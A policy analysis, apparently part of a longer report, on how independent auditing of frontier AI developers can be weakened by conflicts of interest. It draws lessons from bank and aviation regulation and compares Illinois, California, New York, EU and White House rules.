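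American banks once had some power over who examined them, because they could change regulator by changing their legal form. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which was funded by fees from savings banks. Washington Mutual, another bank the OTS supervised, supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. A US Senate investigation later found that OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over five years, but the agency had not forced the bank to correct them. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the OTS.

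The examiners had found many of the problems, so the main failure was in authority rather than knowledge. The agency's dependence on its biggest client may not fully explain its leniency, since other regulators also underestimated the risks before the 2008 crisis. But that dependence shows that F can return even when the client doesn't hire the examiner directly.

Working closely with a company can subtly weaken evaluators' independence. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Staff told him that examiners were too deferential to the banks, and one said he had seen this happen within three weeks of starting the job. METR's team should learn more by working alongside Anthropic's staff, but may also find it harder to write something that embarrasses them. Rotating evaluators between companies would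 reduce this risk, but new evaluators would lack some of the knowledge their predecessors had built up.

Examiners can have authority without understanding new technology. Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026) reports that regulators postponed some cybersecurity examinations in May so that banks could study Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. The OCC was also trying out the model, so for a time examiners were learning about the danger alongside the banks. The delay may have been sensible, and people familiar with it said it didn't mean less oversight.

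A shortage of expertise also helps explain why the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of its work on the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it has long let some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts on its behalf. The agency used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to it. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing selected and managed them.

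The people who checked Boeing's work for the FAA depended on Boeing for their future careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A law passed in 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes, requires the FAA to approve the people who do this work and forbids manufacturers from interfering with them.

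AI regulators will also be tempted to delegate safety checks, since most people who understand frontier models in detail work for the companies that build them. The FAA's experience suggests that regulators who delegate should at least keep control over who does the checking and who can fire the checkers.

### Rules on checking developers

Illinois has gone further than any other American state. Neither California nor New York requires frontier developers to have independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The table compares the main rules, including the voluntary White House Accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026.

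| Rule | Who must have a check | Who chooses the checker | What becomes public | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, from 2028 | The developer | A summary and a redacted audit report | The attorney general can enforce the law |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | A company that volunteers | Criteria for approving evaluators | Nothing automatic, but a court can consider an audit |
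| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | The client | A register of auditors | The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Not applicable | The developer's own safety documents | The attorney general can enforce the law |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk", if the European Commission decides to investigate | The Commission | No general duty to publish the evaluation | Fines, required changes, or restriction or withdrawal of the model |
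| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | The company | No legal duty to publish | No legal penalty |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but can't make the fee depend on the result. Auditors must get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and must name the people involved, describe their methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

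The ban on results-based fees removes only the crudest incentive. A developer could pay the full fee for a critical report and then hire someone else the following year, so F would hardly change. In this respect the Illinois system looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. But the Illinois reports become public, and journalists and rival companies will read them, which should make exposure more likely than it was under Gujarat's old system.

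The audit also covers only whether a developer has met the law's requirements, which include writing, publishing and following its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that set a very high threshold for what counts as dangerous could follow its plan and pass. The auditor wouldn't have to say whether the threshold was sensible, though outsiders could criticise it because the plan is public.

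Employees may do as much as auditors to expose a false claim. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, large developers in Illinois must give employees an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on the company's response. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says California lets employees responsible for AI safety risks sue over retaliation. But ordinary people can't sue developers for breaking the main safety rules, because only the attorney general can enforce them in all three states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

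California is building an AI auditing profession before requiring anyone to use it. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency must decide by 2028 how to select "independent verification organizations" qualified to assess AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

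An earlier draft would have given certified developers a much larger benefit, which legislators dropped. In injury lawsuits, courts would have presumed that these developers had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but also made a lenient certifier more valuable to them.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of completing an audit of it. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join a developer a month after the audit still has a reason to please it.

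The EU has the strongest rules on appointing evaluators. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model and its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has held these powers since August 2026. But it doesn't have to evaluate every model, so how well the powers deter developers depends on how often the Commission uses them and whether it has enough capable staff.

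### Whether governments can do the checking themselves

A government evaluator doesn't need a developer's fees, and it may know things that private evaluators don't. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the British and American institutes with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence and threat modelling, which they can combine with technical knowledge of AI to judge which attacks are realistic. Anthropic has an interest in praising governments that it works with and sells to, but few private groups could match a government's access to intelligence.

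The British institute, AISI, is better funded than its American counterpart. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the following year. If testing one agent on a hacking benchmark costs $50,000, $10 million would pay for only 200 tests, with nothing left for salaries. Developers pay far more than either government, so both institutes have to rely partly on people's sense of public duty to attract staff.

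Both institutes have expertise, but they have tested models mainly through voluntary agreements, and neither has had a general power to demand access to a model or stop its release. A developer unhappy with a report could offer less access next time, so the institutes have something to lose by being critical, even though no developer pays them.

Governments have other reasons to want AI companies to do well. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology oversees AISI, but it also seeks investment from AI companies and runs GOV.UK Chat on an Anthropic model. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry. These interests don't make the institutes' staff dishonest, and AISI was frank about the limits of GOV.UK Chat's safeguards. But an institute with its own budget, a fixed term for its director and a right to publish could more easily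 report something its minister didn't want to hear.

Governments could instead supervise private auditors. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would have CAISI license auditors, review their findings and revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the state bill, explains that large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. Developers would still choose which licensed firm to hire. CAISI would then need fewer testers, but it would need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit.

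### The case against compulsory audits

Critics of compulsory audits argue that there aren't yet enough standards or qualified people. In a letter quoted by the California committee, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate complained that he could see nothing in an early version of SB 315 to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then added rules on qualifications, but the trade group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

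The groups have a point that the field is immature, but standards could take a long time to develop if nobody has to buy an audit. The United States began requiring listed companies to publish audited accounts in the 1930s, before accountants had agreed on much of what an audit should include. In 1938, the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have recorded about $19 million in stock and customer debts that didn't exist. Its auditors hadn't looked for the stock, because accepted practice didn't require it. The profession soon required auditors to observe stock counts and confirm debts with customers.

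Investors had false assurance in the meantime, so this example supports both sides. One compromise is to start with questions that an auditor can answer reasonably well, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised and acted on its alerts. Illinois has mostly done this, and gave auditors about a year and a half to prepare. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In 2024 it thought governments and companies should experiment before setting standards for outside testing. By June 2026 it was calling for compulsory testing, with public or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent.

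Cost is another objection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) recorded an estimate that enrolling AI auditors and handling complaints about them would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, although legislators later changed the bill. Developers would also have to pay for the audits, and their staff would spend time answering questions and finding documents. These costs are small compared with the revenue of the largest developers, but the audits could delay useful products and the benefits people would get from them.

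Audits could also help large companies at the expense of smaller ones. A $5 million audit would take 1% of annual revenue from a developer with $500 million in sales, but only 0.025% from one with $20 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, while technology trade groups opposed it. The two companies may sincerely want more scrutiny, but they can also afford audits more easily than most competitors. Illinois' revenue threshold protects start-ups from the direct cost, but the biggest developers could still hire most of the few capable evaluators, leaving smaller companies that wanted an audit with a long wait.

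The hardest objection to answer is that audits can give false assurance. Gujarat had required audits for 13 years before the experiment began, and even the regulator considered the reports useless. An AI audit that poor might be worse than none if it made people less careful, and some experiments on certification labels suggest people would trust it anyway.

But the Gujarat experiment also showed that such audits can improve when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor and someone checks the auditor's work. Clear reporting would help too. A developer that passes the Illinois audit will be able to tell the public that an independent auditor found that it complies with a safety law. Customers could easily conclude that the model is safe, when the auditor may have established only that the company followed its own plan.
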